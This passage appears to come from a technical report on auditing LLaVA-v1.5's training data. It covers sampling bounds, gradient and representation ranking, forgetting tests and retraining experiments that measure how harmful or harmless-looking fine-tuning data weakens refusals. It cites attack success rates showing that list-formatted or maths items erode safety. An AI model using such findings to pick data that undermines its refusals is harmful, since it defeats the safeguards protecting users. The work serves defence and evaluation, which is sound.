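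If the auditor reads 3,000 unflagged items and finds no harm, the upper limit on the harmful share is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Across the whole dataset, that still allows about 665 missed examples, more than two and a half times the number that Llama Guard flagged. Lowering the limit to about 66 examples would require reading 30,000 items, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

Splitting the data by source makes the sample much more useful. If all 3,000 items come from the 40,000 ShareGPT conversations and none is harmful, the upper limit on missed examples in that source is about 40. This result doesn't cover the other sources, so the auditor should still read some items from each. Most answers in those sources are a word or a set of coordinates and take only seconds to check.

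When a sample contains harmful items, the auditor scales up the count separately for each source. Three harmful conversations among 1,500 from ShareGPT would suggest about 80 in the whole source, but with only three cases the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 230. A more efficient design samples more heavily from items the guard scored just below its threshold, where missed harm is most likely, and gives each of those items less weight in the estimate.

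Auditors can also find harmful items the classifiers missed by searching for items that resemble known harmful ones. For *MONET*, the developers took a small set of explicit pictures and inspected the 100 most similar images in the filtered data, measuring similarity with numerical representations from an image model. They found no further harmful content. An auditor could run the same kind of search starting from the confirmed ShareGPT chats. This method finds near-copies well, but it can't put an upper limit on how much harmful content was missed, because the search doesn't cover items unlike those already found.

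The upper limit rises further if reviewers overlook harmful items. If they overlook one in five and find none in a sample of 3,000, up to about 830 harmful examples could remain, rather than 665. An auditor who removes 247 flagged items and then gets this result can't rule out that the "clean" dataset still contains more harmful examples than the scan removed.

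## Ranking training examples by their effect on the model

A guard classifier labels an item by its content, but an auditor also needs to know how training on the item changes the model. Some flagged items, such as the one answered with four coordinates, probably have little effect on the model's refusals, while some harmless-looking items weaken them.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, measured the effect of harmless-looking items in Alpaca, a public set of text instructions. They removed openly harmful items, ranked the rest by their similarity to known harmful answers, as measured inside the model, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 most similar. The attack success rate on 520 harmful instructions rose from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca items and 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful items.

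### Comparing gradients

Gradient matching estimates how much a training step on one item would help the model to produce a known harmful answer. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on item z. A step on z with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·g(z), and the loss on a harmful answer z′ then falls by about

η · g(z)·g(z′)

where the dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. A positive value means that training on z also makes the harmful answer more likely. The estimate is accurate only for small steps.

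He and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten harmful answers about illegal activities to get g_harm, and those of safe replies to the same ten requests to get g_safe. The score of an item is

score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because these usually show whether the model is refusing. They also scaled the gradients to the same magnitude, because the ranking otherwise favoured short answers. This bias would be a serious problem for LLaVA's data, where most answers are short.

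Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (−0.8, 0.6). The first weight controls whether an answer opens with a refusal. The second controls features that harmful answers and refusals share, such as ordinary grammar. Three invented items would score as follows:

| Item | Scaled gradient | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
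| Harmful answer to a jailbreak | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Numbered list of picnic ideas | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Coordinates for a crude phrase | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

A guard classifier might flag the jailbreak and the coordinates but pass the picnic list, even though the list affects refusals more than the coordinates do. Without the safe replies, the coordinates would score 0.60 and seem fairly dangerous.

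He and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When they ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful answers alone, training on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 46.6%, and training on the 100 lowest-ranked gave 53.1%, so the ranking did not identify the more harmful examples. Subtracting the similarity to safe replies changed these figures to 66.5% and 3.8%.

Scaling discards the size of the gradient, so a compliant answer that the base model would already have given can score as high as one it would have firmly refused to give. An auditor can save each gradient's original size and compare it among examples with answers of similar length.

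### Which harmless items weaken refusals

Many of the top items in He and colleagues' gradient ranking were requests for lists or arithmetic. With harmful answers about illegal activities as the reference, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca items were requests for lists. With hate speech as the reference, 32 were maths or unit conversions. Fine-tuning on 100 random list items gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on 100 random maths items gave 56.3%.

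The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which He et al. changed only the format of 100 random Alpaca items, rewriting the answers as lists, for example by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such answers teach the model to open with something other than a refusal, which fits the evidence that the first few tokens matter most.

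These experiments show that the items can weaken refusals when the model trains on nothing else. Each run made five passes over 100 items in batches of 20, for a total of 25 updates. In a full dataset, other items dilute the effect. One pass over all of Alpaca gave 34.6%, which is higher than the result for 100 random items but about half the result for the chosen ones.

Later work casts doubt on any fixed list of suspect formats. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked the 939,343 text items in Tulu 3, another public instruction dataset, by gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers, then removed the top 20%. If maths were especially harmful, they should have removed more than 20% of it, but they removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of the three maths sources. Within one of these sources, they more often removed solutions in which code had failed to run. They also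 removed short, direct exchanges, such as a greeting answered with an offer of help. Reddy and colleagues propose that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that the patterns are only suggestive.

A useful test would therefore be to fine-tune one copy of Vicuna on 100 of LLaVA's one-word answers and another on 100 of its longer ones, then compare how often they refuse harmful requests. A large difference would suggest that the format of visual questions can make a model less safe even when the content is harmless.

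### Comparing internal representations

Representation matching is cheaper because it doesn't require gradients. The model reads an item, and the auditor saves the list of numbers in its final layer at the last token of the answer, written h(z). For each known harmful answer z′, the auditor then selects the items with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(h(z), h(z′)) = h(z)·h(z′) / (‖h(z)‖ ‖h(z′)‖)

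where ‖h‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The 100 Alpaca items this method selected gave 71.0%, compared with 66.5% for gradients. It did worse than gradients on Dolly, another instruction dataset, with 31.8% against 53.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it ranked the items backwards, since the 100 most similar to harmful answers gave 18.3% and the 100 least similar gave 47.3%. Two items can have similar representations without changing the weights in similar ways, so He and colleagues consider gradients more reliable.

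Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, improved the method by choosing the layer more carefully. They made each layer's weights 10% or 20% stronger or weaker and counted how often the model refused a set of harmless requests that it tended to refuse wrongly. The layer with the largest effect was the 13th in Llama 3 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. At that layer, they averaged the representations of harmful answers and of refusals, and scored each item by

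score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

where r(z) is the representation at the chosen layer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca items with the highest scores, and the attack success rate on HarmBench went from 3.5% to 39.0%. A random 1,000 gave 18.5%, and the 1,000 that He and colleagues' gradient method chose gave only 12.5%. On the older Llama 3, however, the two methods were almost equal, at 35.5% and 35.0%. Since the better method varies even between closely related models, an auditor should test a ranking on the model under investigation, by fine-tuning on its top items, its bottom items and a random set.

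### The forgetting test

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and harmless data forget the harmful items fastest when they later train on safe examples. Their test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the data under suspicion, and save the result.
2. Fine-tune that model further on safe examples, for 1,000 steps by default.
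3. Give both models every question from the suspect data, and measure how closely each answer matches the training answer.
4. Flag the items on which the match has fallen by more than 0.1.

If y is the training answer and s is a measure of shared words called ROUGE-1, the forgetting rate is

r = s(answer before safe training, y) − s(answer after safe training, y)

For example, if the match falls from 0.80 to 0.55 on a harmful conversation, r is 0.25 and the test flags the conversation. If the match falls from 0.80 to 0.76 on a photo description, r is 0.04 and the description stays.

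The test needs no guard classifier or examples of harmful answers. An auditor of a finished VLLM can also skip the first step, because the developers have already trained the model on the suspect data. But the safe examples must match the type of harm. When Zhao and colleagues used safe examples about a different type, the model forgot harmful items no faster than ordinary ones. The effect was also absent in the smallest model they tested (334 million parameters) and clearest in the largest (LLaMA 7B).

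Harmful items made up at least a quarter of the data in these experiments. When they made up a quarter, the F1 score was 82.3% for biased items, 81.2% for toxic items and 68.7% for harmful conversations. If precision and recall were both 68.7%, the test wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless items. At the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 170 of the 247 harmful items in LLaVA's data and wrongly flag about 69,000 others, so about one in 400 flagged items would be harmful.

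The test has two more difficulties with LLaVA. A one-word answer matches either completely or not at all, so a small change in the model can make the forgetting rate jump from 0 to 1. LLaVA-v1.5 is also trained on each item only once, so it may never learn to reproduce many of the long answers and would then have little to forget. The test would work best on the ShareGPT conversations alone, with a threshold based on how well the model had learned each conversation.

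### How well the rankings find harmful items

Researchers usually test a ranking by hiding known harmful items in ordinary data and checking how close to the top those items rank. The usual measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the auditor moves down the list. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the share of harmful items in the data.

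In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a test with a low share of harmful data. They mixed 41,573 ordinary conversations with 127 safe replies to risky prompts and 97 harmful answers, all from the ToxicChat dataset. The paper gives the harmful share as below 0.025%, but by these counts it is 0.23%, about six times the share that Llama Guard flagged in LLaVA. A second test used 121 safe and 65 harmful answers from XSTest-Response.

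They first ranked training examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers the trained model produced. This worked poorly because long answers contain many ordinary words. Instead, they had Llama Guard 3 screen the training data, checked its flags by hand and used the confirmed examples as the reference.

| Method | AUPRC on ToxicChat | AUPRC on XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
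| OpenAI Moderation | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30.3% | 82.5% |
| WildGuard, another guard classifier | 44.5% | 85.9% |
| Gradient ranking with Llama-3-8B | 52.0% | 74.1% |
| Gradient ranking with Gemma-2-9B | 49.1% | 64.1% |

Gradient ranking did better than the guards on ToxicChat and worse on XSTest-Response, where the harm is more explicit. Even on ToxicChat, only 51 of its top 100 items with Llama-3-8B were harmful, compared with 46 for WildGuard, so an auditor would still have to read many harmless examples.

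WildGuard identified the harmful XSTest examples more accurately, but Llama-3-8B was safer when retrained without the top 100 examples in the gradient ranking. The attack success rate was 5%, compared with 15% when the examples on WildGuard's list were removed instead. This is what one would expect if an example's effect on the model matters more than how harmful it looks, but the test had only 20 prompts, so the difference is one successful attack versus three. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, also compared the two methods by removing the top 30 examples and retraining. Gradient ranking improved safety more than WildGuard did in the setting where gradient ranking performed best.

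Detection scores can be much higher on easier data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method combining gradients and representations that detected 250 harmful items among 5,000 with an AUPRC of nearly 100%. The harmful items came from a different dataset than the ordinary ones, so differences in style may have made them easier to detect.

Other studies look for items whose harm isn't obvious from the text. Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code with closely matched secure code, using models that had become broadly misaligned after training on the insecure code. The gradient score ranked a random insecure item above a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model (chance is 50%). In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues found that removing training items according to their scores and retraining the models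 could considerably strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. A simple rating of how harmful each answer looked also identified the important items, so an auditor may gain little from the more compute-intensive method when the suspect data is openly bad.

The evidence for ranking examples by gradients is stronger when the data looks clean. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 ranked highest by gradients and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the rest. An automated jailbreak succeeded against this model 37.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on the full dataset. When a language model chose which 20% to remove based on content, the rate was 47.3%.

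Their ranking also removed items that an auditor would want to keep. It discarded 39.4% of the items from WildJailbreak, a source that includes refusals, and one discarded item was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Reddy and colleagues compared items only with unsafe answers, so refusals on the same subjects may have scored highly too. Subtracting the similarity to safe replies, as He and colleagues did, might prevent this. A guard's labels for the question and the answer would help a reviewer spot any refusals that still score highly.

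### What it costs, and whether it works on a VLLM

In *ICONS*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025) first trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B briefly on a random 5% of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction items, so that the model could follow instructions about images. They then computed a gradient for every item and compared it with the gradients of test questions from several visual tasks. Computing the items' gradients took about an hour on 100 A6000 GPUs, and the compressed gradients filled 103 GB. Training on the highest-ranked fifth of the data preserved 98.6% of the full dataset's performance, while a random fifth preserved 95.8%.

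Wu and colleagues ranked items by usefulness for visual tasks and did not measure refusals. *Less is More* (2024) also uses gradients to choose useful LLaVA items. These studies show the calculation is practical on image data, but no published study seems to have tested whether gradient matching, representation matching or the forgetting test can find the items that make a VLLM less safe.

An auditor could adapt the method of Wu and colleagues by replacing the visual test questions with harmful answers and refusals. Reference requests without images may resemble the ShareGPT items simply because neither has an image. Ranking training items with and without images separately, each against reference examples of the same kind, would reduce this problem. The reference requests should also differ from the prompts in the safety benchmark, or the ranking will favour items that affect those prompts.

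The compute needed for a full ranking varies widely. *VisNec* (2026) lists six methods for selecting useful LLaVA data, which take between 9 and 73.5 H100 GPU-hours, compared with 76 for fine-tuning on the full dataset. Reddy and colleagues ranked 939,343 text items in about eight H100 GPU-hours because they used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and computed gradients for only its last four blocks. Their ranking still improved the safety of larger models from other families. But Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores work best on the model that produced them, so Vicuna or an early LLaVA checkpoint is a more reliable choice than a small substitute.

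The usual shortcut is to score only a shortlist. At the speed of Wu and colleagues' calculation, the 247 items that Llama Guard flagged would take about two minutes on one GPU. Scoring them could show which are likely to have weakened refusals, but not whether harmless-looking items did more damage. Adding the 40,000 ShareGPT conversations would take about six GPU-hours at the same speed, or somewhat longer because of their length. An auditor should also score a few thousand random items from the other sources, to check whether the flagged items rank above ordinary questions about photographs.

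## Retraining without the flagged examples

A classifier's label or a high rank is only a prediction that a training example weakens refusals. To test that prediction, the auditor removes the flagged examples, fine-tunes the same base language model again with the same recipe, and repeats the safety tests. If nothing else differs between the two training runs, the flagged examples caused any difference in the ASR. Comparing a VLLM with its base model can't isolate their effect, because fine-tuning introduces the harmful and harmless examples together.

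Zong and colleagues removed the items that Llama Guard had flagged from LLaVA-v1.5's training data, then retrained the 7B and 13B models, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. They scored answers by checking for refusal phrases. By this measure, all four retrained models answered fewer harmful text prompts than the originals but more than Vicuna. They concluded that removing harmful data improves safety but doesn't fully restore it.

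### How much of the lost safety came back

The size of the improvement is easier to judge as a share of the original loss. If A is the ASR, then

recovered share = (A_original − A_cleaned) / (A_original − A_base)

A share of 0 means cleaning changed nothing, and a share of 1 means the cleaned model is as safe as the base model on that test. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the unsafe XSTest prompts, the share is (26.5 − 22.5) / (26.5 − 9.5), or 24%. The prompt counts below assume 520 AdvBench prompts and 200 unsafe XSTest prompts.

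| Model and method | Test | Vicuna | Original | Cleaned | Fewer prompts answered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full | AdvBench | 3.28% | 6.45% | 5.77% | 3 or 4 | 21% |
| 7B, full | AdvBench under pressure | 69.42% | 78.27% | 73.27% | 26 | 56% |
| 7B, full | XSTest unsafe | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 8 | 24% |
| 7B, LoRA | AdvBench | 3.28% | 10.62% | 5.96% | 24 | 63% |
| 7B, LoRA | AdvBench under pressure | 69.42% | 82.31% | 75.96% | 33 | 49% |
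| 7B, LoRA | XSTest unsafe | 9.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% | 19 | 44% |
| 13B, full | AdvBench | 0.38% | 2.12% | 1.73% | 2 | 22% |
| 13B, full | AdvBench under pressure | 49.81% | 74.23% | 63.46% | 56 | 44% |
| 13B, full | XSTest unsafe | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% | 7 | 78% |
| 13B, LoRA | AdvBench | 0.38% | 4.42% | 0.96% | 18 | 86% |
| 13B, LoRA | AdvBench under pressure | 49.81% | 82.69% | 63.27% | 101 | 59% |
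| 13B, LoRA | XSTest unsafe | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 8 | 44% |

The shares range from 21% to 86%, partly because some come from very small losses. On XSTest, the original 13B model with full fine-tuning answered nine more prompts than Vicuna, and cleaning removed seven of those. One more or one fewer answer would change that share by 11 points. Under the pressure to agree, the 13B model with LoRA answered 171 more prompts than Vicuna, so one answer changes the share by only 0.6 points. The four shares from the pressure test range only from 44% to 59%.

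The share of the safety loss that cleaning recovers can understate the effect of the harmful data. In a hypothetical example, the base model answers 10% of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on either the harmless or the harmful data alone raises this to 25%, and fine-tuning on both raises it to 27%. Cleaning then recovers only 2 of the 17 points, or 12%, even though the harmful data alone would have added 15. Any harmful items that Llama Guard missed also stay in the cleaned data, so the remaining loss includes their effect.

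### Whether a few prompts could explain the difference

The McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts, shows which of these differences could be due to chance. LLaVA-v1.5-7B with full fine-tuning answered 53 unsafe XSTest prompts when trained on the original data and 45 when retrained without the flagged examples. If the retrained model refused 10 prompts that the original answered and answered 2 that the original refused, the p-value is 0.039. If it refused 11 and answered 3, the p-value is 0.057. The published totals are consistent with both cases, so they don't show whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level.

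On plain AdvBench, the same model improves by three or four prompts, and the 13B model improves by two. Neither improvement can be statistically significant, even if no prompt changed in the other direction.

The evidence of improvement is stronger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the improvements on the two AdvBench tests are significant at both model sizes, regardless of which individual prompts the original and cleaned models each failed on. On XSTest, the 7B model's improvement of 19 prompts would not be significant if the cleaned model answered more than about 30 prompts that the original had refused, but this is unlikely. With full fine-tuning, the only improvement certain to be significant is the 13B model's under pressure to agree.

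For the fully fine-tuned 7B model, the improvement came with more false refusals. Cleaning lowered the share of safe XSTest prompts that it answered from 91.2% to 83.06%, about twice the drop on the unsafe prompts. The gap between the two answer rates shrank from 64.7 points to 60.6, so the cleaned model refused more often but separated harmful requests from harmless ones slightly less well. Cleaning worked better on the 7B LoRA model, which answered 88% of the safe prompts both before and after, while its answer rate on the unsafe ones fell by 9.5 points.

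### How much two training runs differ by chance

The McNemar test accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the randomness of training. Two runs on the same data can produce models with different ASRs because the seed determines the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the initial values of the added matrices. Zong and colleagues report one cleaned model for each size and method, with no repeated seeds.

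Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation in two text-only models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on the Alpaca and Dolly instruction sets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the resulting models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. The largest difference was for Llama, which complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that spread came from random sampling of the answers, which Zong and colleagues avoided by using temperature 0. Still, the nine-point difference is more than twice the four-point improvement of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on XSTest.

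Fraser and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made every combination substantially less safe than its base model, whatever the seed. The choice of seed therefore matters less for showing that fine-tuning weakens refusals than for estimating how much cleaning the data restores them.

The original and cleaned LLaVA models may differ in more than their seeds. Zong and colleagues trained the cleaned models, but Liu and colleagues probably trained the originals, since Zong and colleagues say they used official model weights. Differences in hardware, software or the handling of missing images could therefore affect the results. Training on the full data with the same setup as the cleaned models would remove this doubt, but Zong and colleagues don't report such a run.

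Tests unrelated to safety give a rough idea of the variation. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about photographs, and removing 0.04% of the training data should hardly affect a model's accuracy on it. Yet accuracy was 1.1 to 1.7 points higher in the cleaned versions of three models, and lower by a similar amount in the fourth. Differences in ASR of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that the removal affected safety.

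The strongest hint of an unlucky original run comes from the 7B LoRA model, which also has some of the clearest safety gains. The original won 56% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, while the cleaned version won 62.3% and the other 7B LLaVA models that Zong and colleagues tested won between 61.5% and 65%. With only 300 questions, some of this gap could be sampling error, but the original may have been worse than a typical run would produce. If so, retraining without any cleaning would have produced part of the apparent recovery.

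All four cleaned models did better than their originals on all three text tests. These 12 comparisons are not independent, because they come from four pairs of models and one unusually safe run would improve all three scores for its pair. If chance alone decided the direction for each pair, all four would improve one time in 16.

### What changes when Llama Guard scores the answers

Zong and colleagues also scored these models with Llama Guard and added the FigStep image test. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after cleaning.

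| Model and method | AdvBench | AdvBench under pressure | XSTest unsafe | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full | 6.92% → 9.42% | 81.15% → 78.08% | 11.0% → 8.0% | 88.80% → 72.60% |
| 7B, LoRA | 12.40% → 8.80% | 85.64% → 65.28% | 15.0% → 7.5% | 83.51% → 75.87% |
| 13B, full | 0.38% → 0.38% | 82.14% → 70.15% | 1.0% → 1.0% | 88.14% → 73.28% |
| 13B, LoRA | 1.00% → 1.00% | 85.60% → 68.41% | 6.0% → 0.5% | 87.23% → 71.06% |

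Most of the scores still improve when measured with Llama Guard, but the largest recovery disappears. Retraining the 13B LoRA model without the flagged examples recovered 86% of its lost safety on AdvBench when measured by refusal phrases, but none when measured by Llama Guard. The retrained model used refusal phrases more often, but Llama Guard still counted the same number of harmful answers.

On the same test, the fully fine-tuned 7B model gave about 36 harmful answers originally and 49 when retrained on the cleaned data. Only 30 of the retrained model's answers lacked a refusal phrase, so at least 19 of its harmful answers contained one, as did some of Llama-2-Chat's. The original model may have given as few as two such answers. Reading the retrained model's 19 or more would show whether cleaning the data made it less safe or only changed how it refused.

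Recovered shares can also become meaningless when Llama Guard is the scorer. With prompts that pressured the models to agree, the original 7B model's ASR was only 0.19 points above Vicuna's, so there was almost no measured loss of safety to recover. Cleaning lowered the ASR by 3.07 points, which gives a recovered share of about 1,600%. The difference in ASR is more useful when the original loss is close to zero.

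Improvement was most consistent on FigStep, where the rate of harmful answers fell by 8 to 16 points in all four models. Vicuna can't read pictures, so it has no base score from which to calculate a share. The drops suggest that the flagged items weakened refusals of requests in pictures as well as typed ones, although the same doubts about single runs apply. Even after retraining on the cleaned data, the models gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the questions.

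Scoring the models with Llama Guard is also a problem because Llama Guard flagged the items to remove. If it misses items like the fake product review, they stay in the cleaned data, the retrained model learns from them, and Llama Guard then labels the resulting answers safe. This would make cleaning look more effective than it is. It can't explain the worse AdvBench score, since it would make that score look better, and it doesn't affect the scores based on refusal phrases.

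### Why the LoRA models changed more

Before cleaning, LoRA models answered more harmful text prompts than fully fine-tuned ones. This surprised Zong and colleagues, since LoRA trains fewer parameters and might be expected to preserve more of the model's earlier behaviour. They conjectured that LoRA learns more effectively from small datasets, and so learns more readily from a few harmful examples. If so, removing those examples should close the gap. The figures below are the LoRA model's ASR minus the fully fine-tuned model's, in percentage points, with ASR measured by refusal phrases.

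| Test | 7B original | 7B cleaned | 13B original | 13B cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| AdvBench under pressure | 4.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| XSTest unsafe | 4.5 | −1.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Four of the six gaps nearly vanish or reverse, but Zong and colleagues go too far in saying this confirms their conjecture. On XSTest, the gap between the 13B models barely changes, and the original 7B LoRA run may have been unlucky. Llama Guard's scores give some support for the conjecture on text, but on FigStep the original LoRA models were slightly safer than the fully fine-tuned ones.

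Research on general forgetting also gives reason for caution. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares how well models retain earlier abilities after learning code or mathematics. After instruction fine-tuning on code, the score for retained abilities was 0.509 with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. On mathematics, the scores were almost equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well. These studies measured general language abilities, and refusals could behave differently, particularly if they depend mostly on the first few tokens.

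The second study also found an exception that could explain LLaVA's results. LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, at high learning rates. High rates are normal with LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, and Zong and colleagues used 20 times the full fine-tuning rate in their later safety training of LLaVA. If the LoRA versions of LLaVA also used a high rate, larger updates could have increased the effect of each harmful example.

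This explanation is compatible with the conjecture but has different practical consequences. If LoRA is more sensitive to harmful data because it trains few parameters, a developer could switch to full fine-tuning. If the learning rate is the cause, lowering it might help. Training models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning at several learning rates, with and without the flagged items, would distinguish between the two explanations.

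### What random removal shows

A removal experiment needs a control that removes the same amount of other data. Reddy and colleagues included one when they tested their filters on Tulu 3, and they trained three models with different random seeds on each version of the data. The table gives the average success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak, as scored by the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | Removed by content | Removed by gradients |
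|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, removing items selected by gradients lowered the rate by 4.7 points, but removing random items lowered it by 2.0. Only the difference of 2.7 points is evidence that the choice of items mattered. For Qwen, removing random items raised the rate by 4.3 points, so comparing the gradient filter with training on the full data understates the filter's benefit.

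In three of the four models, removing examples by content was hardly better than removing them at random. One possible reason is that the content filter, like the gradient filter, also deleted refusals. It removed 32.8% of WildJailbreak and 87.5% of the hard-coded items. Zong and colleagues may have had the same problem on a smaller scale, because they removed whole samples. The flagged chat about Christmas, for instance, also contained safe responses.

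### A better test on LLaVA

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by training several versions of LLaVA on the same machine. Removing 247 random items out of 665,000 should have almost no effect on refusals, so that control mainly measures how much results vary between training runs. The random items should come from the same sources as the flagged ones and have answers of similar length. Otherwise, most of them would have one-word answers about photographs, while many of the flagged items may be long chats.

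| Change to the training data | What the run tests |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the auditor's training reproduces the published model |
| Replace the 247 flagged items | The effect of the flagged items |
| Replace 247 similar unflagged items | Variation between runs |
| Replace only the flagged items without images | Whether text conversations account for the effect |
| Remove all 40,000 ShareGPT conversations | The effect of the whole source, including missed harmful items |
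| Remove 40,000 LLaVA-Instruct items | The effect of losing that many items with free-form answers |

Replacing flagged examples works better than deleting them. A deletion shifts later examples into different batches, so two runs with the same seed soon diverge for reasons unrelated to harm. If the auditor replaces each flagged conversation with a harmless one from the same source, the rest of the training order stays the same. Leaving the flagged answers out of the loss also preserves the order and needs no replacements.

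The runs that remove whole sources help locate the cause. If replacing the flagged items barely changes the ASR but removing ShareGPT lowers it sharply, Llama Guard probably missed the most damaging conversations, or harmless conversations also weaken refusals. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can put back the conversations that a second guard model labels safe and train again. A small change after removing ShareGPT is harder to interpret, because the source probably also contains refusals by ChatGPT, and losing those could cancel the benefit of removing the harmful answers.

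The number of seeds depends on the variation between runs. Let s be the standard deviation of the ASR across seeds and d the difference the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the number of seeds for each version of the data is roughly

n = 16s² / d²

To detect a four-point difference, such as the one on XSTest, the auditor needs at least four seeds if s is two points and about 16 if s is four. Training all six versions with four seeds each would take 480 hours, or 20 days, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. An auditor with less time could drop the last three versions and still have the most important control.

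The effect of the flagged items is the average ASR of the control runs, in which similar unflagged items were replaced, minus the average ASR of the runs in which the flagged items were replaced. The recovered share should also use the control average in place of the original model's ASR. A confidence interval for either figure should come from resampling both the seeds and the prompts.

A scorer that was not used to choose the items should judge the answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that conclusions about a fine-tuned model's safety depend on how researchers measure it. Llama Guard's harmfulness scores for two Qwen models fluctuated widely after fine-tuning on ARC (multiple-choice questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Much of LLaVA's training data also has very short answers, so a scorer that works well on Vicuna may be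 less reliable on LLaVA.

Part of this work needs no training, because all four cleaned models are in ys-zong's *VLGuard* collection on Hugging Face. ys-zong describes the 7B weights as LLaVA-v1.5-7B retrained after harmful samples were removed. An auditor can run the original and cleaned models on the same prompts, save every answer and score the answers with an independent scorer. This would supply the prompt-by-prompt results that the McNemar test needs, along with the 7B model's puzzling AdvBench answers. It can't show how much the results would differ after another training run.

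### Whether the result holds for newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison on a newer VLLM, testing the base model against versions fine-tuned on the original and cleaned data. *HoliSafe* (2026) describes safety training for LLaVA-v1.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL on data that includes about 10,000 LLaVA items from the set Zong and colleagues cleaned. The training data also includes 10,215 examples from HoliSafe's own safety training set, so the effect of cleaning can't be isolated.

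The closest recent evidence comes from text-only models. *DataShield* (2026) took 10,000 items each from Alpaca and Dolly and removed the 20% that its method ranked as most likely to weaken safety. Filtering generally lowered the attack success rate, but sometimes left it far above the base model's. A Llama 3 model trained on filtered Dolly data answered 60% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 test, compared with 12.75% for the base model. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety.

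The effect also differs between base models. *DataShield* reports that fine-tuning on the full Alpaca data caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. The recovered shares for Vicuna-based models therefore can't predict the result for a VLLM built on another language model.

Repeating the test on a recent model also takes far more compute. If each item took as long as it did for LLaVA-v1.5, one run on the 22 million samples of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 would take about 660 hours on the same machine. An auditor could train on a 5% subset instead, but would have to choose how many flagged items to keep. Keeping all of them makes their share of the data about 20 times larger, while keeping 5% of them leaves a twentieth as many harmful examples. Running both versions would help to show whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the data matters more.

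## Telling the effect of harmful data apart from the effect of fine-tuning itself

Retraining LLaVA-v1.5 without the examples Llama Guard flagged as harmful restored only part of the safety it had lost. The rest of the loss could come from harmful examples that Llama Guard missed, or from the model forgetting some of its safety training while learning from the harmless examples. Image inputs may add to the loss, because the base language model was trained to refuse harmful requests using only text.

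### The case for harmful examples

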